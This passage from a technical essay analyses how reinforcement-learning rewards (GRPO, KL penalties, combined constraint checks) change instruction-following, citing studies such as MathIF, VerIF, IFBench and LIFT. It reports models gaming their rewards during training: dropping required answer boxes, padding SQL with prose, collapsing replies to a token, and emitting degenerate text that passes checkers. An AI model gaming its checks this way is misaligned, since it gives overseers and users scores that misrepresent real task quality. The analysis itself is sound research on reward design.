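$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,a) = q(1-q)\,\bigl[P(a=1 \mid \text{correct}) - P(a=1 \mid \text{wrong})\bigr].$$

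So training lowers adherence if the model's correct responses follow the rule less often than its wrong ones, and raises adherence if they follow it more often. If both follow it equally often, adherence stays the same. It also stays the same on prompts where the model is always right or always wrong.

This covariance compares different responses to the same prompt, so the effect of training depends on whether short replies to a given question are correct more or less often than long replies to that question. The overall pattern across questions doesn't determine the effect. For example, short replies may be correct more often overall because the model gives short, correct replies to easy questions and long, wrong replies to hard ones.

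### An example with a length rule

Suppose the rule is "be short", and the model's replies to one customer question have the starting probabilities below. Let $e^{1/\beta} = 4$, so $\beta \approx 0.72$.

| Reply | Starting probability | After multiplying correct replies by 4 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Correct and long | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Wrong and short | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
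| Wrong and long | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 |

Correctness rises from 40% to 73%, while adherence to the length rule falls from 50% to 36%. The covariance between correctness and adherence at the start is $0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.1$. Multiplying it by the change in $\lambda$, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, gives a predicted fall in adherence of 13.9 points, compared with an actual fall of 13.6 points.

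Adherence falls even though correct, short replies rise from 10% to 18%. Most short replies were wrong before training, and training removes many of those wrong replies. A benchmark that checks only the rule would show the drop in adherence but not the benefit to customers. Whether the retailer should worry depends on whether it wants short replies for their own sake.

In this model, adherence cannot fall below its rate among the original correct replies, here 25%, which it approaches as $\beta$ approaches zero and the wrong replies vanish. The retailer could estimate that rate before training by sampling several replies per question and checking whether each gets the refund right and follows the four rules. If correct replies include the closing line as often as wrong ones do, a reward for correctness does not directly favor dropping it.

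If we swap "short" and "long" in the two correct rows and in the two wrong rows, the same training raises adherence from 50% to 64% instead of lowering it.

Real training only loosely follows this calculation. It stops before the optimum, and because all prompts share the same weights, behavior learned on refund questions can spread to other conversations. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of responses. Many runs use no KL penalty. Without one, multiplying every probability by $e^{\eta r}$ at each step and renormalizing would still produce the same family of distributions, with the sum of the step sizes $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, but gradient updates to a neural network don't do this exactly.

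In the calculation, the ratio between equally rewarded responses also stays the same, so one in four correct replies is short both before and after training. In a real run, chance and shared weights can change that ratio, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective restores it.

### MathIF and the apparent trade-off with reasoning

Mathematics is a good place to look for this effect because developers often reward models only for a correct final answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which adds rules to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. A program can check all 15 rules, which cover length, language, keywords, punctuation, letter case, bullet points, and required openings or endings. A third of the prompts have one rule, a third have two and a third have three.

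Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on 50.71% of the prompts. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-4B reached 44.05%, while the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama reached only 41.43%. Adding constraints made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.43% of the problems without constraints and 64.29% with them.

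Fu and colleagues then sorted the responses of four models by whether the answer was correct and whether it followed every constraint. Responses that did both were rarer than those that did only one, which they interpret as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But the same pattern would appear if the two abilities were unrelated and each had a success rate below 50%. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.67% of the problems and followed all constraints on 17.14%. If the two were independent, 5% of its responses would do both, 26% would only be correct and 12% would only follow the constraints. To test for a negative covariance, we'd have to check whether the share that did both was below that 5%, ideally using many responses to each problem.

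#### What happened when the researchers trained the models

The training experiments are more informative than comparisons between finished models. Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they collected worked solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and kept 18,000 that were correct and not too long. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One variant added a "format reward" of 0.1 when a response contained the markers around its reasoning. This reward was unrelated to the formats that MathIF prompts request.

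The table gives prompt-level accuracy as a percentage, with the corresponding number of prompts out of 420 in parentheses.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL alone with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 (42) | 7.86 (33) | 7.86 (33) | 9.52 (40) | 10.95 (46) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 (67) | 7.86 (33) | 7.62 (32) | 10.48 (44) | 14.52 (61) |
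| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 (39) | 7.86 (33) | 7.14 (30) | 8.33 (35) | 7.62 (32) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 (41) | 8.09 (34) | 8.57 (36) | 7.85 (33) | 7.86 (33) |

Qwen2.5-7B shows the clearest loss. It passed 67 prompts before training, 33 after SFT and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. But its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 23.10% after SFT and 28.39% after reinforcement learning alone. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the drops in prompts passed are about 3.6 and 2.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them, at least for SFT.

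Fifteen of the sixteen trained versions scored below their starting model, but several of the differences are tiny. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B passed two fewer prompts and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed four fewer. McNemar's test cannot give a $p$-value below 0.05 for such small net losses, however many prompts changed between pass and fail. Six of the trained versions each passed 33 prompts, which may mean that a few dozen prompts are easy enough for almost any answer to pass.

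None of the four starting models had instruction tuning, so they had little rule-following to lose. The retailer's model starts out following rules much better, so it could lose more, or it may have learned to follow them firmly enough to keep most of that ability. Fu and colleagues report that reasoning models scored lower on IFEval than instruction-tuned models built on the same base. But the models in each pair differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

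This kind of loss doesn't require a reward. In the SFT results, Qwen2.5-7B lost more prompts from imitating QwQ-32B's solutions than from reinforcement learning.

With the format reward, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 61 prompts, although its mathematics accuracy was 24.80% instead of 28.39%. In their comparison of finished models, Fu and colleagues suggest that separating the reasoning from the answer may help a model follow constraints. That could explain the recovery, but the same reward made almost no difference to the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

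#### The effect of longer reasoning

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, varying the maximum response length from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Responses that exceeded the limit received no reward, so a tighter limit effectively added a length rule to the reward. In the table, "constraints satisfied" is the average share satisfied per prompt.

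| Length limit in training | Prompt-level accuracy (%) | Constraints satisfied (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The average share of constraints satisfied falls each time the token limit increases. Prompt-level accuracy rises by two prompts between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, although Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in both measures of rule-following. The 1,000-token and 8,000-token runs differ by 20 prompts, or 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points if we treat them as separate samples.

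The 4,000-token run is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between mathematics accuracy and rule-following. Its mathematics accuracy rose by 3.9 points, while the number of MathIF prompts it satisfied fell by one. Extending the limit to 8,000 tokens reduced that number by another 11 without improving mathematics accuracy.

Two further results suggest that longer reasoning itself reduces rule-following. The same 1.5B model satisfied fewer constraints on the primary-school problems when "Wait" was added each time it would have stopped, which made it keep reasoning. Across three other models, responses with longer reasoning followed fewer constraints. This correlation is weaker evidence, because harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, and models also followed fewer constraints on those problems.

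Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the final answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B followed the constraints rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, or 65 more prompts, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. For the 1.5B model, constraint-following rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, while correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the average share of constraints satisfied barely changed, from 32.26% to 33.14%, and correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

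The Qwen3-32B result shows that a model can fail to apply a rule it can still follow. It doesn't confirm that distance was the reason, because stating a rule twice also emphasises it. Repeating the rule immediately after the first statement would help separate the two explanations. The drop in correct answers with a reminder also varies too much between models for the retailer to assume it will be small.

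### Formats that disappeared during training

Two studies from late 2026 describe models that stopped using a required format because the program or model scoring them didn't enforce it. These cases are useful because the researchers could compare the score used in training with a stricter one.

#### Correct answers without a box

In mathematics training, models usually put the final answer in a markup box so that a program can find it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using two checkers. The lenient checker reads the boxed answer or, if there is no box, the last number in the response. The strict checker accepts only boxed answers. If a model stops boxing its answers, its lenient score can stay high while its strict score collapses.

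This happened in some early runs that also rewarded brevity. The researchers adjusted the credit for each correct response by

$$-\lambda_{\text{len}}\,\frac{L_i - m}{L_{\max}},$$

where $L_i$ is the response's length, $m$ is the average length of the correct responses in its group, $L_{\max}$ is the token limit and $\lambda_{\text{len}}$ sets the strength. Two of three Qwen3-4B runs stopped boxing their answers. Their strict accuracy ended at 16.5% and 7.7%, while lenient accuracy stayed high. Leaving out the box saves a few tokens, so the length term may have favoured unboxed answers directly.

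Drift also occurred without any length reward. Singh and colleagues count an evaluation as drifted when lenient accuracy exceeds strict accuracy by more than 10 points. When they doubled the learning rate for Qwen3-0.6B, 49 of 408 evaluations drifted, spread over 14 of 24 runs. With the same random seeds at the normal rate, one evaluation drifted. The faster runs finished with lenient accuracy 2.7 points higher, so they would look better on that score alone, but their strict accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 41.0% at the normal rate.

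These runs had no KL penalty, and the lenient checker gave a correct answer the same credit with or without a box. The reward therefore did not penalize dropping the box, which may explain why some runs lost the format and others with the same settings did not.

Singh and colleagues then retrained several of the set-ups that had drifted, using the strict checker as the reward. None of the 2,196 evaluations drifted, and accuracy did not fall. In one comparison, where Qwen3-0.6B was trained for twice the usual budget, lenient accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the strict reward. They did not retrain the runs with the length reward, so we don't know whether a strict checker would prevent drift when another part of the reward works against the format.

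#### SQL queries surrounded by prose

The other case involves Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL database queries. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several rewards. One was the logarithm of the probability that DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned to "correct" when judging each response. The final evaluator accepted a query, either on its own or inside a single code block, only if the response contained no other text.

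Two of the three runs with this reward improved from 47.9% to 61.5% and 60.3%, and the third scored 0%. In that run, 1,030 of 1,034 test answers had the query in a code block surrounded by prose, and the evaluator rejected them all. None of the first 400 training responses had this format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The judge rated 270 of those 391 as more likely correct than not.

The average reward fell during the drift to prose, from −1.10 over the first 400 responses to −1.41 over the last 400. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* therefore attributes the failure to a judge that didn't penalise the new format, rather than one that encouraged it. A reward curve wouldn't have revealed the problem, but response length would have, because it grew from about 30 tokens to 67 while the other Spider runs stayed between 21 and 41.

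This run did have a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.003$. At the optimum derived above, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to another by $e^{0.01/0.003} \approx 28$. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure, but a penalty this small does little to protect a format.

In the same experiments, when the reward depended only on whether the answer to a commonsense question was right, answers in two of three runs shrank to a bare "Answer: X" with no explanation. In one, the length fell from 82 tokens to at most five within 15 steps. The other later recovered. All three runs finished with accuracy between 67.9% and 70.3%, so accuracy was little help in detecting the missing explanations.

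*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an even more extreme collapse in training on HealthBench, a set of health questions. When one judge model scored the responses, Qwen3-1.7B's average response fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. So optimising for a score doesn't always make models wordier. A collapse like this would bring the retailer's replies well under 80 words and also remove the closing line.

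### Adding the rule to the reward

If adherence falls because the reward ignores a rule, the obvious remedy is to score the rule too. Suppose the retailer adds a bonus $w$ for each short reply, so the total reward is $r + wa$. At the start of training, the rates of change are

$$\frac{dA}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(r,a) + w\,\mathrm{Var}(a), \qquad \frac{dC}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Var}(r) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,a),$$

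where $C$ is the probability of a correct reply. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,a) = -0.1$, $\mathrm{Var}(a) = 0.25$ and $\mathrm{Var}(r) = 0.24$. Adherence therefore rises if $w$ is above 0.4, and correctness rises if $w$ is below 2.4. Any bonus between those values improves both at first, even though correct replies tend to be long.

The retailer could also reward only replies that are both correct and short. With the same factor of 4, correctness would rise from 40% to 54% and adherence from 50% to 62%. Correctness would rise less than if the retailer rewarded correctness alone, but 31% of replies would be both correct and short, compared with 18% under that reward. This approach fails if the model almost never produces a reply that is both correct and short, because training can only reinforce sampled responses.

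Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, offer the best evidence that this can work in practice. They trained three reasoning models on 26,000 instructions in two stages:

1. The first stage uses constraints that a program can check. The reward is a weighted average of the constraints satisfied, multiplied by a score for whether the response is fluent and answers the question. A response that meets every constraint with nonsense earns nothing.
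2. The second stage adds mathematics problems and constraints that need a language model to judge. A response earns a reward only if it satisfies every constraint, and for mathematics problems the final answer must be correct as well. This stage also gives the reasoning more credit when it makes the final answer more predictable, to discourage answers that contradict the reasoning before them.

Training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average on six instruction-following benchmarks from 48.09% to 58.31%, a relative gain of 21.25%. Its average on six general reasoning benchmarks rose by 5.80% in relative terms. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following average rose from 70.71% to 74.58%, a relative gain of 5.47%, and its reasoning average rose by 1.58%. On IFEval, strict prompt-level accuracy rose from 57.99% to 70.70% for the 7B model and from 83.73% to 89.78% for the 8B model.

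So a model can get better at reasoning without getting worse at following rules. But one ability may still limit the other even when both improve. With the same amount of training devoted entirely to mathematics, the model might have gained more than 5.80% in reasoning, and the difference would be the improvement it gave up to follow rules. Mu and colleagues describe the second stage as restoring general reasoning, which suggests that training on constraints first had weakened it.

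Much of the gain in rule-following also seems to come from simply rewarding constraints, whatever the method. VerIF, an earlier method that rewards them, brought the same 7B model to an average of 57.81%, half a point below PARIF, and scored slightly higher than PARIF on strict IFEval.

Adding rules to the reward doesn't necessarily improve every kind of rule-following, either. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 70.71%, and the version trained with IFDecorator, another such method, averaged 70.86%. Training raised strict accuracy on IFEval from 83.73% to 85.50% and the third-turn score on Multi-IF, a multi-turn instruction test, from 71.76% to 75.58%. But strict accuracy on IFBench, another test of explicit constraints, fell from 31.01% to 26.19%.

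## When the reward scores several rules at once

Suppose the retailer adds all its rules to the reward. The scoring program then returns a separate result for each rule, but GRPO needs a single number. How the retailer combines the results affects which rules the model learns, and training can make the model break a rule more often even when following that rule raises the reward.

### How GRPO turns checks into an update

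GRPO handles each training prompt in four steps:

1. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each response against each constraint and combines the results into a reward $r_i$ for response $i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. This gives the response's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
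4. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Larger advantages have larger effects, within a limit on how far one update can go.

The advantage applies to the whole response. If a reply stays under 80 words but omits the closing line, training makes both behaviors more likely or both less likely.

With $m$ constraints, and $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 if response $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, the two simplest rewards are

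$$r_i^{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}, \qquad r_i^{\text{all-or-nothing}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}.$$

The first gives partial credit. The second pays only for a response that satisfies everything, as prompt-level accuracy does.

### Four responses and three rules

Suppose the model samples four responses to a prompt with constraints A, B and C:

| Response | A | B | C | Average reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
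|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average rewards have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6. Response 3 is the only one that obeys C, but it scores below the mean, so training makes it less likely. Averaging $A_i c_{ij}$ over the group gives the net push on each rule, which is +0.25 for A, +0.50 for B and −0.25 for C. Each value is a covariance between the score and the rule, as it was for a rule the reward ignored. Here the reward does give credit for C, but not enough to make up for the other rules that response 3 breaks.

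Every response obeys exactly one of A and C, so together they add 1/3 to every score, and the scores differ only by whether a response obeys B. Doubling the weight on C would give response 3 the same score as responses 1 and 2, but training would then reduce compliance with A by as much as it increased compliance with C. No weighting can raise compliance with both, because the model never sampled a response that obeys both.

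Under the all-or-nothing reward, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. That changes if the group has a fifth response that satisfies all three rules:

| Net push on each rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, four responses | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| All-or-nothing reward, four responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward, five responses | +0.21 | +0.43 | +0.11 |
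| All-or-nothing reward, five responses | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

With the fifth response included, both rewards encourage all three rules, and the all-or-nothing reward most strongly encourages C, the rule followed least often. But a response that follows all three rules can be hard to get. If 2% of the model's responses do so, a group of eight will include at least one of them only about 15% of the time.

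Some training methods therefore give partial credit plus a bonus for full success. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues) adds 1.0 when a response satisfies every constraint, on top of separate rewards that range from 0.02 for an exact opening or ending to 0.20 for an exact number of sentences. On this scale, the retailer's closing line would earn very little reward unless the reply also obeyed every other rule. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for satisfying every constraint, −2 for none and partial credit in between. Such a bonus or penalty would not change the group of four, because every response there satisfies some of the rules but not all.

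### Combining the scores before or after normalisation

So far, the program has combined the checks into one reward before GRPO normalised it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this order changes the weights. Let $R$ be the main reward, let $C_k$ be 1 when a response violates constraint $k$, and combine them as $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$. Normalising $S$ gives

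$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i} \;-\; \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{k,i},$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group and each $Z$ is a component after its own normalisation. The weight that acts on constraint $k$ is therefore $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, not the $\lambda_k$ that the developer chose.

For a pass-or-fail rule that a share $p$ of the group obeys, $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the responses obey the rule and 0.24 when one in sixteen does. If two such rules have the same nominal weight, the rarely obeyed one counts about half as much. A rule that nearly every response obeys also counts less.

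Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each component before combining them, so that $A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$ and the chosen weights apply directly. However, this makes rare events influential. If only one response in sixteen obeys a rule, its normalised score for that rule is 3.9, even if it passed by luck or through a checker error. Normalising first doesn't restore C's influence in the group of four either. A and C are exact opposites there, so with equal weights their normalised scores cancel and the combined score still depends only on B.

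The method also adjusts each constraint's weight in the reward during training. The developer sets a target for each constraint, such as including the closing line in 99% of replies. The constraint's weight rises while the model misses the target and falls once the model meets it.

They tested both orders on GSM8K, a mathematics test, with three Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The main reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required answers to be correct, follow the required format and give an integer.

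| Model size | Correct, combined first (%) | Correct, normalised first (%) | Tokens, combined first | Tokens, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 64.0 | 71.2 | 247 | 293 |
| 3B | 75.1 | 80.2 | 335 | 350 |
| 7B | 73.1 | 88.7 | 120 | 257 |

When the 7B model was trained on rewards combined before normalising, its answers were less than half as long as when the rewards were normalised first, and far more of them were wrong. A format check would have missed this, because both versions used the format correctly about 99% of the time. Normalising first cannot fully explain the better result, because GDPO, an earlier method that also normalises first but doesn't adjust weights to meet targets, reached only 76.8% with the 7B model.

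Girgis and colleagues also tested an all-or-nothing reward, though for planning a car's path rather than writing text. The benchmark score falls to zero if the car breaks any hard rule, such as by causing a collision. Training a 3B vision-language model directly on this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real driving scenes. They attribute the drop to the model getting no learning signal whenever it breaks even one rule. Treating the rules as separate constraints raised the score to 0.743 when they combined the rewards before normalising, and to 0.774 when they normalised before combining.

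### Stabilising the calculation

Dividing by the spread causes other problems when a reward can take only a few values. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them for the average reward. First, a small difference in reward can produce a large advantage. If seven of eight responses get the same score and the eighth gets a lower one, the eighth has an advantage of about −2.6, whether it broke one extra rule or all of them. Second, the advantages don't reflect the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/3 produce the same advantages as 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so training can encourage a poor response as strongly as a perfect one. Third, if all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing, even when the responses obey different rules.

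MDP-GRPO makes three main changes. It samples each group at several temperatures (settings that control randomness) so that the responses differ more. It also mixes in a second advantage that compares the reward with a fixed midpoint instead of the group's mean,

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{m}\,\bigl(r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

Lastly, it limits extreme advantages and makes negative ones count more than positive ones.

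These changes don't protect a rule that conflicts with the others. With the paper's settings, responses 1 and 2 in the group of four would have advantages of about +0.77, and responses 3 and 4 about −1.24. Training would discourage the only response that obeys C, and would do so more strongly than it would encourage the two highest-scoring responses. The fixed midpoint can also reinforce a failure. If every response obeys A and B but breaks C, each scores 2/3, above the midpoint, so training encourages all of them.

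Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. The table shows prompt-level accuracy with eight responses per group. The custom test has 500 prompts built similarly to the training set. FollowBench uses a language model to judge some of its constraints.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | MDP-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
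| Gemma-2-2B, IFEval | 45.1 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, custom test | 18.8 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FollowBench | 52.9 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 46.8 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, custom test | 20.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, FollowBench | 59.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

Most of the improvement on IFEval and the custom test comes from ordinary GRPO with the average reward, so that reward works reasonably well overall despite the problem with C. MDP-GRPO adds less than 2 points on IFEval, and the standard error of that difference is about 3 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples. Using only some of the changes often worked better than using all of them. For example, Llama-3.2-3B reached 62.5% on IFEval with the fixed midpoint alone.

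The gains were also uneven across rules. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues found that compliance improved mainly for constraints on format, punctuation, length, and openings and endings, and improved little for constraints on the response language. They suggest that these rewards correct lapses in compliance better than they teach new knowledge.

### Adding a judge for rules that code can't check

Some requests, such as "be warm", need a judge instead of code. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of check. Code scored length, format and keyword constraints, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged the rest, such as style and content. Each check gave 1 if the response satisfied every constraint of its kind and 0 otherwise. The reward was the average of the two scores, so a response that passed only one check earned 0.5.

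Training on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each raised strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5% for Tulu 3 SFT, an 8B model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 59.9% to 75.6% on the same measure. Tulu 3 SFT also rose from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, which tests rules in the system prompt.

Accuracy improved on most IFEval constraint types, especially length, keywords and content, which the training data covered. Language did not improve because its accuracy was already 100%. The other exception was "Startend", the group that covers exact endings and wrapping the answer in quotation marks. The retailer's closing line belongs to this group, so a higher overall score after similar training would not guarantee that the model includes the line more often.

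Peng and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 SFT with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF, third turn (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code checks only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Judge checks only the style and content rules | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Judge checks every rule | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code and judge together | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

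Rewarding only the code checks improved IFEval by 6.3 points but lowered CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, by 4 points. The model seems to have become better at following rules that a program can check at the expense of other rules, and IFEval alone would not have shown the decline. About 78% of the constraints in the training prompts needed a judge, so the code-only reward ignored them. A training set with mostly code-checkable rules might not produce the same drop in CFBench.

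The models mostly kept their general abilities. Tulu 3 SFT's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.4% on GSM8K and barely changed on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from 36.4% to 36.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. The DeepSeek model gained 3 points on GSM8K but lost 1.4 points on a harder mathematics test and about a point on AlpacaEval 2.

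### Whether the training carries over to new rules

A retailer that trains a model on today's rules will eventually want to add another. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark that tests how well training carries over to new rules. Its 300 prompts cover 58 constraint types that IFEval doesn't include. One type requires two declarative sentences for every question in the response. The paper also adds 29 types for training, separate from both benchmarks.

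Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when it appeared, although many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench.

Their training runs give more direct evidence. They trained models with GRPO on prompts that combined IFEval's types with the 29 new ones:

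| Model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | IFBench before (%) | IFBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |

Training on known constraint types carries over to unseen ones, but the models still fail more than half of the new prompts. The Tulu model's accuracy rose in every category the researchers list, from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints on individual words but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting.

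Wang and colleagues found similar transfer with a different training method. Their smallest self-trained model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, scored 37.5% on IFBench, up from 27.5%, although its final reinforcement learning stages used only Chinese prompts.

The variety of the training rules matters too. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints. It did consistently worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as an exact match, and often better. The retailer would do better to train with many word limits than with 80 alone, particularly if it might change the limit later. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter-case or format constraints made little difference.

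Where a rule appears in a conversation can also affect the results. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations in which the user gets an answer and then asks for a rewrite that follows a rule. Accuracy on IFEval's constraints in this setting was 90.2%, compared with 85.2% after training on single-turn prompts. But accuracy on single-turn prompts was 81.5%, compared with 89.1% after single-turn training. Training on both kinds of data recovered most of that loss, with accuracy of 89.5% on the rewrite conversations and 86.6% on single-turn prompts.

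### Replies that satisfy the checker and little else

If the reward checks only the retailer's four rules, a reply that consists of nothing but the closing line earns full marks.

Models can learn such shortcuts during training. *LIFT* (2026) reports a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B that used Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints with an almost all-or-nothing reward of 1 for satisfying every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of the answers were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for nested quotation marks along with a mathematics question, and the model replied with a string of quotation marks and numbers. When the same model trained on *LIFT*'s own constraints and reward, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer was both that short and high-scoring.

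The shortcut is different when a prompt requires a long answer. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a problem about flower prices and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

Smaller losses of quality are harder to spot. After training on the checks alone, the Tulu 3 8B DPO model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. GPT-4.1 also rated the trained model's answers to benchmark prompts below the original model's. That rating is weaker evidence, because the prompts given to GPT-4.1 left out the constraints, and an answer that obeys an odd rule will often look worse when the rule isn't shown. The AlpacaEval 2 result is more worrying for the retailer, since it suggests that answers to ordinary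 requests got worse too.

The AlpacaEval 2 score rose in VerIF, which seems to conflict with this result. But the VerIF run started from an earlier Tulu 3 checkpoint that scored only 7.9%, and the two trained models ended with similar scores, 22.0% and 21.3%. The evaluations are not fully comparable, since the finished Tulu 3 model scored 39.9% in one and 34.5% in the other. Still, training that would damage a better model may appear harmless when the starting model has little answer quality to lose.

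Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a reward model that scores general quality. A response that satisfied at least some constraints gained 1 point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 if it wasn't. The resulting model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the original 33.5%, and 86.1% on IFEval. But it scored only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the model trained on checks alone. It was also trained with smaller groups of responses, so the quality score may not explain the whole difference.

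*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter reward. A response earns 1 only if it satisfies every constraint and a language model, after inferring what the user wanted, judges that the response delivers it. The bare closing line would earn nothing. But fewer responses earn the reward, which brings back the problem of groups in which every response scores zero. Mu and colleagues' comparison also showed that checking intent does not guarantee better results on new rules.

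Qin and colleagues warn that training may favour responses that meet more constraints at the expense of coherence and fluency. They add an SFT loss to keep the model's writing close to expert responses. For the retailer, those responses would need to follow the four rules, or the SFT loss would work against the reward.

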